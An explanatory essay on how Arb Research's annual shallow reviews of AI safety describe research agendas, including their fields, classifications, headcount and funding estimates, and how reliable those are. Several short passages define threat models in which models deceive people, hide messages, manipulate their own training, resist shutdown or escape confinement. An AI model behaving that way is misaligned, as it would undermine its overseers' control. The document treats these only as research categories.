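# How the Shallow Reviews of AI Safety Describe Each Research Agenda: Fields, Estimates and Reliability

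## What are the shallow reviews, and what does an entry contain?

Since 2023, a small team around Gavin Leech, founder of the consultancy Arb Research, has published a yearly list of current research in technical AI safety, called a "shallow review". Researchers in this field test what AI models can do, study their internals, change how developers train them, or try to prove things about their behaviour. Each edition of the review is a long web post made up of short entries. Each entry describes one line of research, called an agenda, under a fixed set of headings, from a one-sentence summary to the names of critics.

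### Authors, aims and money

Leech and Stag Lynn wrote the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, published on 27 November 2023. Stephen McAleese, David Mathers and a contributor who signs as jordine joined them for the second, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, published on 29 December 2024. Leech had thanked Mathers for comments on the first edition. The author names for these first two editions come from the list of posts by technicalities, Leech's account on the discussion forum LessWrong.

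The third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, appeared on 17 December 2025 as a company project. Leech's *academic cv* lists the annual review as his work from 2023 to the present. His co-authors in 2025 included lenz, an AI governance researcher in Metro Manila, and Tomáš Gavenčiak, who answered readers' questions under the 2025 post. Stag Lynn's role is less certain. Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*, a copy of the company's own project list, credits 27 people, including Stag, with all 37 of Arb's 2025 projects, without separate credits for each project.

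Leech made the first list because he thought nobody could improve how a field uses its people and money without knowing how it uses them now. The existing maps of alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) were mostly too old to help. He wanted readers to be able to search the page for an idea they half-remembered from a conference, or find out roughly how many people were working on it. Directing donations was not the main aim. The first list ended with "See you in 5 years", but the next one came out thirteen months later.

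The 2024 review is meant for a wider readership. It aims to help new researchers find a topic and policy staff find out whom to ask. It also aims to show funders what already has money, and how much, but acknowledges that this was proving hard. The 2025 review no longer mentions funders in its stated aims and no longer collects funding totals.

Nobody paid for the 2023 edition, but Leech disclosed some ties. He often worked with the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which has two entries in that edition, and he had worked with the team behind shard theory, which has one. Arb also held an open-ended grant from the funder Lightspeed. Donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, funded the 2024 edition, with a top-up from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* lists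 the grant as $5,000. Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, funded the 2025 edition. The same funder is listed in the "Funded by" line of many entries. The 2024 grant is too small to matter much, but the funding is relevant to anyone using the reviews to judge that funder's grantees.

### What counts as an agenda

The *Methodology* page on the 2025 edition's website defines a research agenda as an abstraction that spans several papers and organisations. A body of work can count as an agenda because it has similar methods, similar aims, or the same leaders and collaborators.

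The 2024 shallow review calls the agenda "an odd unit". An agenda can be larger than one team, and a researcher can belong to several agendas. Using agendas as the unit also leaves out exploratory work, because without something like a manifesto there is nothing to write an entry about.

The entries vary greatly in size. One 2023 entry, on the brain circuits behind social and moral instincts, covers a single person, Steve Byrnes. Another, on "prosaic alignment", covers the ordinary training that companies use to make their models behave, with an estimated thousand full-time staff. Leech wrote in that entry that this was not really an agenda, and the 2025 review described the same work, now renamed "iterative alignment", as leaderless and unselfconscious. By contrast, it described Anthropic's research programme on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a neural network, as very coherent. Because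 entries differ so much in size, readers can infer almost nothing about how much effort goes into a section from its number of entries. Adding up headcounts across entries will also count some people twice.

The Shallow Reviews arrange the agendas in a tree. In 2023 the main branches were understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. The 2024 review noted that much of the best work had ended up under "miscellaneous", and said this might mean that either its categories or trees in general were wrong. The 2025 review kept the tree but replaced the division between understanding and control with one between black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour, and white-box work, which looks inside it. An agenda can therefore change branches between editions even if the research stays the same. Agendas with no public output in the year go in a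 separate list at the end, and those known to be inactive go in a "graveyard".

### Scope, inclusion and checking

All three editions leave out AI policy, governance and activism. Leech explained in 2023 that such work gets attention anyway. He first wanted to list only alignment research in the strict sense, but people pointed out that this would exclude most of the field's work, including evaluations of model capabilities. So he widened the scope to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He did not search for academics who do relevant work under other names.

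He included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it. He guessed that this put the list a couple of months behind.

The 2024 authors searched more widely. They started from the previous year's list and searched conferences and the preprint site arXiv. They also collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and reviewed the top hundred by reader votes and novelty. They then chose what to include by "vibes", their word for whether the work seemed relevant to them. The results could be haphazard. The 2024 review initially omitted Byrnes, who had been in the 2023 one. He mentioned this in the comments, and the authors put his section back.

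The 2025 review is limited to work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. The reviewers took all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They also searched forum posts, other people's reading lists and a year of Twitter. With some help from software, they collected more than 3,000 candidate links and included 700 to 800. The list of exclusions also grew longer. Misuse, AI rights and general capability evaluations are out of scope, and Arb Research added that the review does not cover security or resilience at all.

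That search can fairly be called "systematic", but the selection less so, because the authors still went through the links by hand and decided what belonged. They warn that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence about relevance. The reviews went from roughly 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The authors say this is because they looked harder and the field grew, so the totals don't measure the field's growth on their own.

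The word "shallow" is meant literally. The 2024 reviewers say they are not specialists in almost any of the subjects and spent about an hour on each entry. The 2025 reviewers spent about two hours on each of some 70 agendas, or around 140 hours in total. Leech gave no such figure for 2023, but he wrote that nobody, himself included, had read all the material, and that the post probably still contained more than ten inaccurate claims. The 2023 edition drew on private correspondence where it could. The later two rely on public information, so they miss whatever organisations keep private.

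Outside readers checked all three reviews. Leech thanked 26 people for comments in 2023, and the 2024 edition thanks 14. In 2025 the authors asked ten friends in the field to review a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. The method page does not record how many of the 50 replied. Many of these readers work on the agendas described, which helps them catch a wrong name or a missing paper but makes them less likely to object to a flattering account of why the work matters.

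According to the method page, the field is growing by around 20% a year, and a manual list will probably stop being sensible at some point. Replying to a reader of the 2025 edition, the authors said they were considering updating the review in real time instead of annually.

### The fields

The table shows which fields each edition uses and gives the new wording where a label changed. "FTE" stands for full-time equivalent, meaning one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount.

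| Field | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "One-sentence summary" | Same | Opening lines, without a label |
| Theory of change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orthodox problems | No | "Which orthodox alignment problems could it help with?" | "Orthodox alignment problems" |
| Target case | No | Yes | Yes |
| Broad approach | No | "Broad approach" | "General approach" |
| Names | "Some names" | Same | Same |
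| Headcount | "Estimated # FTEs" | Same | "Estimated FTEs" |
| Outputs | "Some outputs in 2023" | "Some outputs in 2024" | "Some outputs", with a count |
| Critiques | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funders | "Funded by" | Same | Same |
| Money | "Resources" | "Publicly-announced funding 2023-4" | No |
| Operational criteria | Five, left unscored | No | No |
| Cross-references | "See also", in some entries | Same | Same |

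The theory of change is the chain of steps by which the work is supposed to make advanced AI safer. The three classifications added in 2024 record which problems from a standard list of alignment problems the agenda might solve, how hard alignment is in the worlds where the agenda would help (the target case), and what kind of work it mainly involves (the broad approach). No edition has a field called "orientation", nor does the table on the 2025 website, but readers can get a general sense of an agenda's orientation by combining the target case and the broad approach.

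The operational criteria were five questions, borrowed from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, about how trustworthy and security-minded a group is. In 2023 Leech printed them with a question mark as the answer, to remind readers how little they know about one another. The 2024 review dropped them on the grounds that the point had been made and the line was clutter.

Some entries leave fields unfilled. The 2023 entry for the scalable alignment team at Google DeepMind gives a summary, a theory of change and one name, Geoffrey Irving, but has question marks for headcount, outputs and funders. The 2025 entry on unlearning (removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model) is typical of the fuller ones. It has a paragraph of theory, a mixed approach ("cognitive / engineering"), a pessimistic target case, three orthodox problems, 16 names, one critique, a list of funders, an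 estimate of 10 to 50 FTEs and 18 outputs. The 2025 edition also has a separate format for the large AI companies, with lines for corporate structure, safety teams, any public alignment agenda and the company's risk framework.

### One entry over three editions

Timaeus is a research group that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, an approach called developmental interpretability. Its entry illustrates the fields well because nearly all of them are filled in for both 2023 and 2024.

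According to the 2023 summary, the group is building tools to detect, locate and interpret phase transitions, which are fairly sudden changes in a model as it learns. The work is inspired by statistical physics, developmental biology and singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics about models in which many different settings produce the same behaviour. The theory of change assumes that structures leave traces as they form. If researchers can read those traces, they can work out where a structure is and how the network implements it, and eventually automate this work. The entry adds that intervening after training may be hopeless, so the aim is to detect deceptiveness and other dangerous traits early.

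The short fields come next. They list four names, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, and a headcount of 10. (Gietelink Oldenziel is also among the people Leech thanked for comments.) The outputs are papers on phase transitions and on degeneracy in singular models, and the critiques field has three links, marked "self", "Ege" and "Skalse". The only funder listed is Manifund, and the Resources field gives $145,000. That is $14,500 for each of the ten people, which cannot be a year's pay, so either the figure covers only part of the group's money or some of the ten drew their salaries elsewhere.

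The summary in the 2024 edition uses "key moments" instead of phase transitions. It also explains a little more of the method, which is to build an idealised model of a neural network, work out what to measure in it, and then take the same measurements on real models. The theory of change is the same but slightly shorter. The new classifications are one orthodox problem (goals that generalise wrongly outside the training conditions), a pessimistic target case and a cognitive approach, meaning that the work tries to understand the algorithms inside the model. The entry also adds George Wang to the names, replaces the old outputs with four new papers, and changes the headcount to "10+?".

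The 2024 entry no longer has a critiques line. Other entries in that edition have "not found" where the authors found nothing, so the omission looks like an oversight. Someone reading only the 2024 entry would miss the three critiques listed a year earlier.

The funding field now lists $700,050, from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds. This field and the earlier Resources field measure different things, so the almost fivefold increase doesn't show that the group's budget grew that much while its staff stayed level. Resources was whatever figure Leech could find. The 2024 field is the total of publicly announced funding over two years, so it may well include the money from the year before.

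In 2025 Timaeus no longer has its own entry. Its work comes under "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability", a broader entry in the white-box section that lists 14 outputs and covers any tools for studying how a model changes as it learns. The method page describes the change in general terms, calling agendas "less charisma-based" than before and more about the type of solution. The figures for Timaeus alone therefore end before 2025, since any headcount given for the broader entry covers more than Timaeus, and the 2025 edition collects no funding totals to compare with the $700,050.

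## What do the theory of change and the classifications mean, and who decides them?

The reviewers either write an entry's summary and theory of change themselves or copy them from the researchers, and an entry does not always show which. The classifications (target case, broad approach and orthodox problems) are the reviewers' own guesses, which they have sometimes changed when a researcher objected.

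### Quoted, paraphrased and imputed theories

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* gives some theories of change in the researchers' own words. For example, one entry covers an Anthropic project to make models print their actual reasoning in readable English, and it quotes the plan to "force a language model to think out loud" and to use the reasoning as a channel for oversight. The review paraphrases other theories, often as a chain of arrows. The one for causal abstractions starts with finding all possible abstractions of a computation and translating them into human language. Researchers would then pick out the useful ones, such as deception, and intervene when a model uses them.

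Quotation marks don't reliably show who wrote a theory of change. The 2023 entry on shard theory, which treats a model's behaviour as the product of many competing influences, quotes a sentence about training methods that favour "human-friendly" influences. The 2024 edition prints the same sentence without quotation marks. The 2023 entry for Vincent Conitzer's game theory group has no quotation marks around its theory of change, but it includes the phrase "our work", so somebody in the group probably wrote it.

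A few theories of change contain very little detail. The whole theory for a project to define disempowerment mathematically is that "formalisms will be useful in the future". In 2024 the reviewers also listed Andrew Saxe's group, which studies simplified models of learning and does only some safety work. Its theory of change is that the group does its research for biological insights and then someone else uses it for safety.

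The clearest case of a theory supplied by the reviewers is the one for iterative alignment. In 2023, when the entry was still called "prosaic alignment", Leech and Lynn gave it a list of "imputed assumptions". Among other things, the list assumes that:

- progress is generally smooth, and dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment;
- models contain no "mesaoptimisers", meaning learned processes that pursue goals of their own;
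- models find it hard to deceive people without practice;
- models learn concepts much like human ones.

On a separate line, the authors gave a "steelman", the best case they could make for the work: developers can observe and correct some kinds of over-optimisation, which might reduce the risk of goals generalising wrongly. They credited Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope with stating "a related view", but named nobody who held all the assumptions.

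*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* dropped the steelman and turned the assumptions into the "Theory of change (imputed)". In the 2025 post, Arb Research removed the word "imputed", added an opening claim that language models "don't seem very dangerous", and put the whole list in quotation marks without naming a speaker. A new reader could easily mistake the list for a statement by the people who do the training.

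The 2025 website makes this more likely. The post prints the list once, as a "general theory of change" for a group of entries, but the website repeats it word for word on the pages for individual entries, including *Inoculation prompting* (2025) and *Inference-time: Steering* (2025). Only the steering page keeps the quotation marks. Inoculation prompting means asking a model to misbehave mildly during training, so that learning to misbehave in one way does not make it more likely to behave badly in general. The list fits this technique badly because one of its assumptions is that training for what developers want will also teach a model to avoid what they don't want, and inoculation prompting is for cases where that fails. The inoculation prompting page names Alex Turner and Alex Cloud just below the list, but nothing on it shows that either holds these views.

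The reviewers were more careful about the name. A commenter had pointed out in 2023 that Paul Christiano, who coined the term, used "prosaic" to describe AI built with existing methods, not the techniques for aligning it. The 2024 review conceded this in a footnote and changed the name, on the principle that people should generally be able to endorse the names others give their work, but it did not apply that principle to the theory of change.

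### Richard Ngo's grid

Two of the classifications come from Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024). Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted to separate alignment research from capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. He argued that sorting research by its effects doesn't work because the effects are hard to predict and often mixed. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it both more obedient and better at tasks.

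He proposed looking at two features of the research itself. The first is whether it aims to improve a model's average performance or to prevent its worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mainly when the model expects nobody to notice. The second is whether it tries to make systems work, to describe their behaviour, or to understand the thinking behind that behaviour. This gives a grid of nine cells, each with a typical example:

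| | Average-case | Pessimistic-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo classes work near the bottom right as alignment research and work near the top left as capabilities research. He called the exact placement of each subfield "inherently subjective". A commenter thought the columns should be "robust vs. fragile" instead, partly because it is unclear what the average is taken over. In the commenter's version, fragile methods are good enough if developers can tolerate failures and fix them one by one, and robust methods are for cases where they can't tolerate even one failure.

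### The reviews' version: target case and broad approach

The reviewers kept Ngo's columns but changed what they mean. The target case describes how hard the alignment problem turns out to be, whereas Ngo's columns describe which kind of model behaviour the research is about. The method notes give these conditions:

- **Optimistic case:** a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches its answers, and its initial training on text gives it roughly human values. It contains no stable mesaoptimisers, its goals are short-term, and it can't easily deceive people without practice. Dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment.
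- **Pessimistic case:** anything between the other two.
- **Worst case:** models commonly seek power and deceive people without practice. They may hide messages in ordinary text, manipulate their own training ("gradient hacking") or coordinate in strange ways.

The pessimistic case has no conditions of its own, so it is a natural default for reviewers who are unsure. For iterative alignment, several conditions of the optimistic case are also in the list of assumptions that the reviewers imputed to the agenda. The "optimistic" tag therefore adds little to the theory of change, since both reflect the same outside judgement of what the work assumes.

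Some research also falls in a different column because the meaning changed. Ngo puts RLHF in the pessimistic column, while the 2024 reviewers tagged iterative alignment, which includes RLHF, as optimistic. He has one cell for scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI on work they can't easily judge. The 2024 entries in that area range from optimistic (using weaker models to supervise stronger ones) to worst-case (having models debate each other). AI control, which tries to get safe work out of models that may be hostile, is worst-case in both schemes.

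The names are also confusing. The 2024 and 2025 method notes both define an "optimistic-case", and a 2024 footnote adds that Ngo calls it "average-case". The 2024 entries mostly use the notes' term. The 2025 entries use "average" instead, though the 2025 notes still call it "optimistic-case" and omit the footnote. "Average" is the easiest of the three cases, but readers could reasonably take it for the middle one.

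For the broad approach, the reviewers used Ngo's rows and added a fourth:

- **Engineering** adjusts a model by repeatedly changing and checking its outputs.
- **Behavioural** work studies the relationship between inputs and outputs.
- **Cognitive** work tries to understand the algorithms inside the model.
- **Maths/philosophy** provides concepts for the other three, and is marked in 2024 as "our addition".

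Ngo's grid has no such row, and he counts agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, as cognitivist science. The notes still refer to his "3x3", though the reviews' version has twelve cells. Many entries also have more than one value, "mixed", or a question mark.

### The orthodox problems

The third classification uses the list in David Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). Dalrymple expanded it from a tweet to explain how his own proposal, the Open Agency Architecture (later Safeguarded AI), would deal with each problem if it proved feasible. In that proposal, people write a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a powerful AI may offer only plans that come with a checkable proof that they meet it.

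Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the 2025 website, calls the list "noncanonical" and says it reflects one view of the field. It also gives the number of agendas tagged with each problem. In the table below, a "pivotal process" is a course of action big enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

| Problem | In brief | Agendas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Value is fragile and hard to specify | Small errors in stating what people value could be disastrous | 24 |
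| 2. Corrigibility is anti-natural | A system with a goal has reason to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| 3. Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | Preventing catastrophe may itself take dangerous AI | 1 |
| 4. Goals misgeneralise | Goals learned in training go wrong in new situations | 29 |
| 5. Instrumental convergence | Very different goals all give reasons to seek power | 8 |
| 6. Pivotal processes need incomprehensibly complex plans | People couldn't check the plans | 0 |
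| 7. Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | People may approve of harmful work | 26 |
| 8. Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | Automated monitors have flaws too | 13 |
| 9. Humans can't be full parties to a "values handshake" | People may be unable to bargain with superintelligent AI as equals | 3 |
| 10. Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | Dalrymple's example is Joseph Stalin | 3 |
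| 11. Someone else deploys unsafe superintelligence first | Possibly after stealing it | 3 |
| 12. A boxed superintelligence might escape | It could hide messages or trick people | 8 |
| 13. Pivotal processes should be fair | They should come as close as possible to benefiting everyone | 4 |

The reviewers describe a tag as their "best guess" about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, so the tag doesn't indicate whether the agenda is likely to succeed.

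The low counts need particular care. In 2024 the reviewers left out problem 6 as largely outside the review's scope, and warned that problems 3, 11 and 13 would appear rarely and with "large error bars". The website lists zero for problem 6 without this explanation, but that zero does not show that the field has overlooked the problem. The count of 6 for corrigibility is better evidence of a gap, but the agendas counted vary widely in size, and some entries list no orthodox problems. Problems 1, 4 and 7 account for 79 of the 128 tags, and are broad enough to fit most work on how models learn or how people check them.

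We can check the tags against Dalrymple's own post, which proposes a solution to each of the thirteen problems, some of them through governance. The entry on guaranteed-safe AI, which covers his programme along with several others, lists only five (1, 4, 7, 9 and 12) in both 2024 and 2025. Some of the difference may be because the entry describes what many teams have in common. But it leaves out corrigibility and problem 8 without explanation, although Dalrymple proposes a shutdown timer for the first and formally verified software for the second.

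### What researchers said about their own entries

The best test of a classification is whether the people whose work it describes accept it, but only a few replied in public. Alex Altair, who runs a small agent foundations group, objected to two tags in the 2024 review. He wrote that his work was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case", and that he wouldn't include problem 9. He explained that his group was trying to understand most of the problems better, rather than solve them, so that others could solve, avoid or postpone them. The reviewers accepted both changes, and the problems field now quotes his explanation instead of numbers.

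A researcher in collective intelligence, which uses AI to help people coordinate, had less success. The researcher wrote that the work was aimed at every level of alignment difficulty, because human coordination matters more if the problem is hard, but the entry still says "optimistic". The entry does list problems 11 and 13, which the researcher had named as targets. When asked whether those two covered the whole agenda, the researcher said that this "cuts off some nuance". The work also concerned messy futures in which very good and very bad things happen together, and a list of ways to prevent disaster doesn't cover such futures.

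Some disputes were about the summaries. In 2023 a commenter doubted that the entries on reward learning and imitation learning captured what their proponents hoped for. Leech and Lynn had described imitation learning as training models on human behaviour, such as which keys a person presses. The commenter said that some of this work shares reward learning's aim of building an AI that stays unsure of what people want, keeps learning, and asks when in doubt. The 2024 edition had no separate entry for imitation learning and kept the old theory of change for reward learning. In the 2025 edition, the summary of the successor entry, on assistance games, mentioned uncertainty about human preferences, but the theory of change was essentially the same as in 2023.

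Nora Ammann, who commented on the 2024 draft, disagreed with part of the summary of guaranteed-safe AI. The reviewers had written that the AI would learn people's preferences about future states of the world, whereas she would specify which states are safe or unsafe. They did not change the summary but put her objection in a footnote. The 2025 summary refers to a "formal safety specification" and no longer mentions preferences.

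The feedback also included praise from a 2023 commenter, who was pleased that people were finally writing good summaries of the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents. The known disputes aren't enough to estimate an error rate, because researchers who disagreed may not have read their entry or replied. But the disputes show that the reviewers' first guesses about target case and orthodox problems could be wrong even for a small group with a clear public identity.

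### The five operational criteria

The criteria that the 2023 edition left unscored came from *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017. The 2023 entries list five of the six dimensions on one line: trustworthy command, closure (the ability to keep research private), operational security, commitment to the common good, and an "alignment mindset". A separate line for resources follows.

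Leech called the unscored line "Chekhov's evaluation" and said that he did not mean to "throw shade". It may have worked as a reminder for the first few entries, but it could not help anyone compare agendas, since every group got the same question mark. The criteria also fit many entries poorly, because Yudkowsky was writing about projects to build AGI. Questions about command and secrecy matter less for a lone researcher such as Steve Byrnes. Filling in the line for the large AI companies would have been more useful, but the reviewers lacked the inside knowledge to do it. The 2024 review dropped the line, and readers lost nothing as a result.

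### A wiki, or one opinionated survey?

One commenter on the 2023 edition suggested, as an alternative, a community wiki in which researchers would write, or at least endorse, the description of their own work. They recognized that somebody would have to decide which contributions were legitimate, and suggested letting readers vote. Another commenter preferred a shared document whose maintainers would accept nearly all changes researchers made to their own topics. In 2024 a reader proposed much the same thing on GitHub, a site where people can submit edits to shared files.

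A wiki would have prevented Altair's mistaken tags and made it clear who wrote each theory of change. It would do little for iterative alignment, which has hundreds of people working on it and nobody to speak for them. Researchers also have an incentive to make their work sound widely useful. The collective-intelligence researcher may well be right that coordination helps at every level of difficulty, but if everyone could choose "all", the target case would soon stop distinguishing between agendas.

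The second proposal was an "extremely opinionated survey", which would adopt one view of the alignment problem and describe every agenda by the assumptions it depends on. The commenter who suggested it thought this would help people with different views find out where they actually disagree, but warned that writing it would require a deep understanding of every agenda. The orthodox problems are a rough version of this idea, since they are one person's list applied to the whole field.

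Doing it properly would take a lot of time. A commenter who had written about three opinionated assessments of other people's agendas said that each took around 100 hours, just to state clearly why they disagreed. The 2024 reviewers spent an hour on each entry. At 100 hours each, the roughly 70 agendas in the 2025 edition would take 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work for one person. Describing an agenda is easier than criticising it, so a fair summary needs far less time. The target case and the orthodox problems are harder, because they depend on what an agenda assumes and what would follow if it worked, and an hour is very little time to work that out.

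## How were the numbers of researchers and the funding estimated?

The headcounts are mostly guesses, and no edition explains how the reviewers arrived at them. For funding, the 2023 edition gives whatever figures Leech could find, the 2024 edition gives totals of public announcements, and the 2025 edition gives no figures. Leech thought headcount and funding "might be a reasonable proxy" for the size of an entry. They can distinguish a one-person project from an industry, but small differences between entries mean little.

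### From single numbers to ranges

In the 2023 review, most headcounts were single numbers, often with a question mark. The entry for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which planned to have AI do alignment research, had "30?", and the entry for provably safe systems had "1??". One project at the non-profit Redwood Research had "2.5?", although the estimate cannot have been that precise. Many other entries had only a question mark.

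*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives the number of researchers in bands for most entries, mainly 1-10, 10-50 and 100+. It keeps single numbers for some small groups, such as 9 for Redwood's work on AI control and 0.5 for a project on the boundaries between agents and their surroundings. The bands hide large changes in size, since a group could grow from 11 people to 49 and stay in the same band.

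In 2025 Arb Research used a wider variety of ranges, including 2-20, 5-50, 20-70 and 100-200. In many of them the top is exactly ten times the bottom, which suggests a guess at the order of magnitude. The ends are not firm limits. For example, the 2025 entry on AI control gives a range of 5-50 for work at Redwood, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Redwood alone had 9 people on this work a year earlier, so 5 would be right only if Redwood had lost nearly half of them and the other four organisations had nobody working on it.

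In 2023 Leech and Lynn used public documents and private correspondence, and the later editions used public information. The 2025 method notes describe in some detail how software collected and sorted links but do not mention headcounts. A few figures came from the researchers themselves. For example, Alex Altair, who runs a small agent foundations group, told the 2024 reviewers "I'd call it 2, averaged throughout 2024", and they used his number.

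Altair's figure of 2 is an average over the year, but other figures may be the number of staff on the day somebody looked, and no edition specifies which to use. The reviewers also don't explain whether managers and event organisers count. The 2023 entry for the AI Objectives Institute specifies "7 researchers", but most entries give only a number. The 2023 notes call the figures "full time employee estimates", which is a different measure from the number of researchers.

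For the largest AI companies, the 2025 edition gives the safety team's share of all staff instead of a headcount. The shares are upper limits, ranging from under 5% at one company to under 1% at another. The comparison doesn't include each company's total staff, which readers would need to convert the shares into headcounts.

### Three entries over time

| Entry | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
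| Iterative alignment | About 1,000 | 1000+ | Over 500 "in some sense" |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | No entry | 10-50 | 2-20 |
| FAR | 10 | 25 | No entry |

The estimate for iterative alignment fell from "1000+" to "over 500" in 2025, but this doesn't suggest that fewer people do this work than in 2023. Both figures are minimums, so a true figure of 2,000 would fit either. The estimates also cover different groups. The 2023 entry named Scale, which supplies training data, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, along with the AI developers. The later editions refer only to most labs' post-training teams, which adjust a model after its initial training. Much of what those teams do is ordinary product work, which may be why the 2025 reviewers added "in some sense".

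Weak-to-strong generalization, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones, is harder to judge. The two ranges overlap between 10 and 20 researchers, so both could be right even if the number didn't change. There are some signs of a real decline: the 2024 entry lists eight names, the 2025 entry lists only three, and Nora Belrose is the only person on both lists. OpenAI's Superalignment team, where Jan Leike and Collin Burns had worked on the idea, also broke up in 2024. But the 2025 edition lists other weak-to-strong papers under a new heading for black-box methods, so some of the same researchers may be counted there.

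The growth of FAR, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems harder to attack, is the most believable of the three changes. Both figures are single numbers for the same organisation. Its funding also suggests growth, since FAR had an income of about $1.5 million in 2022 and funders announced about $10.3 million for it over 2023 and 2024. The 2025 edition has no entry for FAR, so the comparison can't be continued.

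The estimate for Anthropic's miscellaneous safety work fell from "60?" people in 2023 to 10-50 in 2024. The 2023 entry covered four areas, including trust and safety and interpretability, while the 2024 entry lists two researchers. The reviewers probably counted a smaller part of the company, so the lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people did this work.

### The Resources field in 2023

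Leech usually added a note on what a Resources figure measured, and the notes matter more than the amounts:

| Entry | Resources | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood (two entries) | $5,300,000 in each | The whole organisation, the year before |
| Reward learning | $12,222,246 | All of CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, in 2021 |
| Indirect deception monitoring | $10,618,729 | All of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) |
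| OpenAI Superalignment | About $100m | Computing power alone |
| EleutherAI interpretability | "$2,000,000?" | A guess, marked as one |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | £3,375,081 | The previous year's income |
| Performative prediction | $33,200 | One researcher's funding |

Redwood's $5.3 million appears in the entries on both control evaluations and anomaly detection, so adding the two would credit Redwood with $10.6 million. The CHAI figure was two years old and covered everything the centre did. The CAIS figure is in an entry on catching misbehaving models, but that entry also names researchers from elsewhere, and CAIS did much more than work on this problem.

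The OpenAI figure of about $100 million was Leech's valuation of the company's promise to give the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured. The team may have received much less. A commenter on the 2024 edition, recalling press coverage, wrote that Leike had accused OpenAI of failing to meet its computing commitments even before the team broke up.

Other entries have descriptions such as "large", "many millions" and "small fraction of Deepmind", which are vague but less likely to mislead than an exact sum for the wrong thing. A reader can safely use the 2023 amounts one at a time, with the notes, but a ranking of agendas by resources would be unreliable because it would compare grants with incomes and computing power.

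### Publicly announced funding in 2024

The 2024 field is narrower than Resources. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives exact totals for some non-profits, including $4,885,349 for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and $2,831,627 for Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous capabilities. These figures are better than most of the 2023 ones because several large funders publish their grants. The figures still leave out private donations and anything a group earns.

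About half of the entries have "N/A" instead of a funding total, which doesn't mean the funding was zero. Google, for example, pays its own safety researchers and does not announce how much. The reviewers did not know who funded concept-based interpretability, which looks for human concepts inside models. Transluce, which builds tools for explaining models, has four named funders but no total. Where the reviewers meant zero, they wrote "none", as they did for the self-funded volunteers at Cadenza.

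Some of the figures given are no more useful than missing ones. The reward learning entry lists funding of ">$1500" but estimates at least ten people and names four funders, so the reviewers probably found one very small grant and little else. The figure is correct as a minimum, but it works out at $75 per person per year.

The edition lists $4 billion in funding for Anthropic, with the note "safety fraction unknown". Investors gave the company this money mainly to build and sell models. All the other sums add up to roughly $100 million, so any total for the field would be almost entirely the investment in Anthropic. It would also leave out the most heavily staffed areas, because the edition gives "N/A" for the funding of iterative alignment, capability evaluations and mechanistic interpretability. For evaluations, the reviewers added a guess of "tens of millions?".

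### The 2025 edition and the funders field

Arb Research wrote in the 2025 method notes, "We don't collate public funding figures", and gave no reason. One likely reason is the difficulty that the 2024 reviewers had already mentioned. Another is the new structure, because funders give money to organisations and the 2025 entries mostly describe types of solution. A single call for proposals can also cover many agendas. For example, one post listed in 2025 announces $40 million from Open Philanthropy for 21 research areas, which nobody could have divided among the entries in advance.

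A few "Funded by" lines still contain amounts, including $289,000 for CAIS under model values and more than $1 million for emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The entry on miscellaneous evaluations still contains "N/A (as a discrete amount)", which looks like a leftover from the old money field. These amounts are too few and too mixed to compare with the 2024 figures.

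The funders field is in all three editions. It lists foundations that made a grant for the work, but also employers, such as Google, and investors in an employer. The 2024 Anthropic entry, for example, lists Amazon, Fidelity and the Ford Foundation, none of which necessarily chose to fund safety research. The 2025 edition uses both "Open Philanthropy" and "Coefficient Giving" for the same funder, so a search for one name will miss some of the grants.

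Some lines seem to have been carried over from an earlier review. The 2025 entry on learning dynamics lists the same three funders, in the same order, as the narrower 2024 entry for Timaeus. The list is therefore good evidence of who funds Timaeus but weak evidence of who funds everyone else in the entry.

### Money per person

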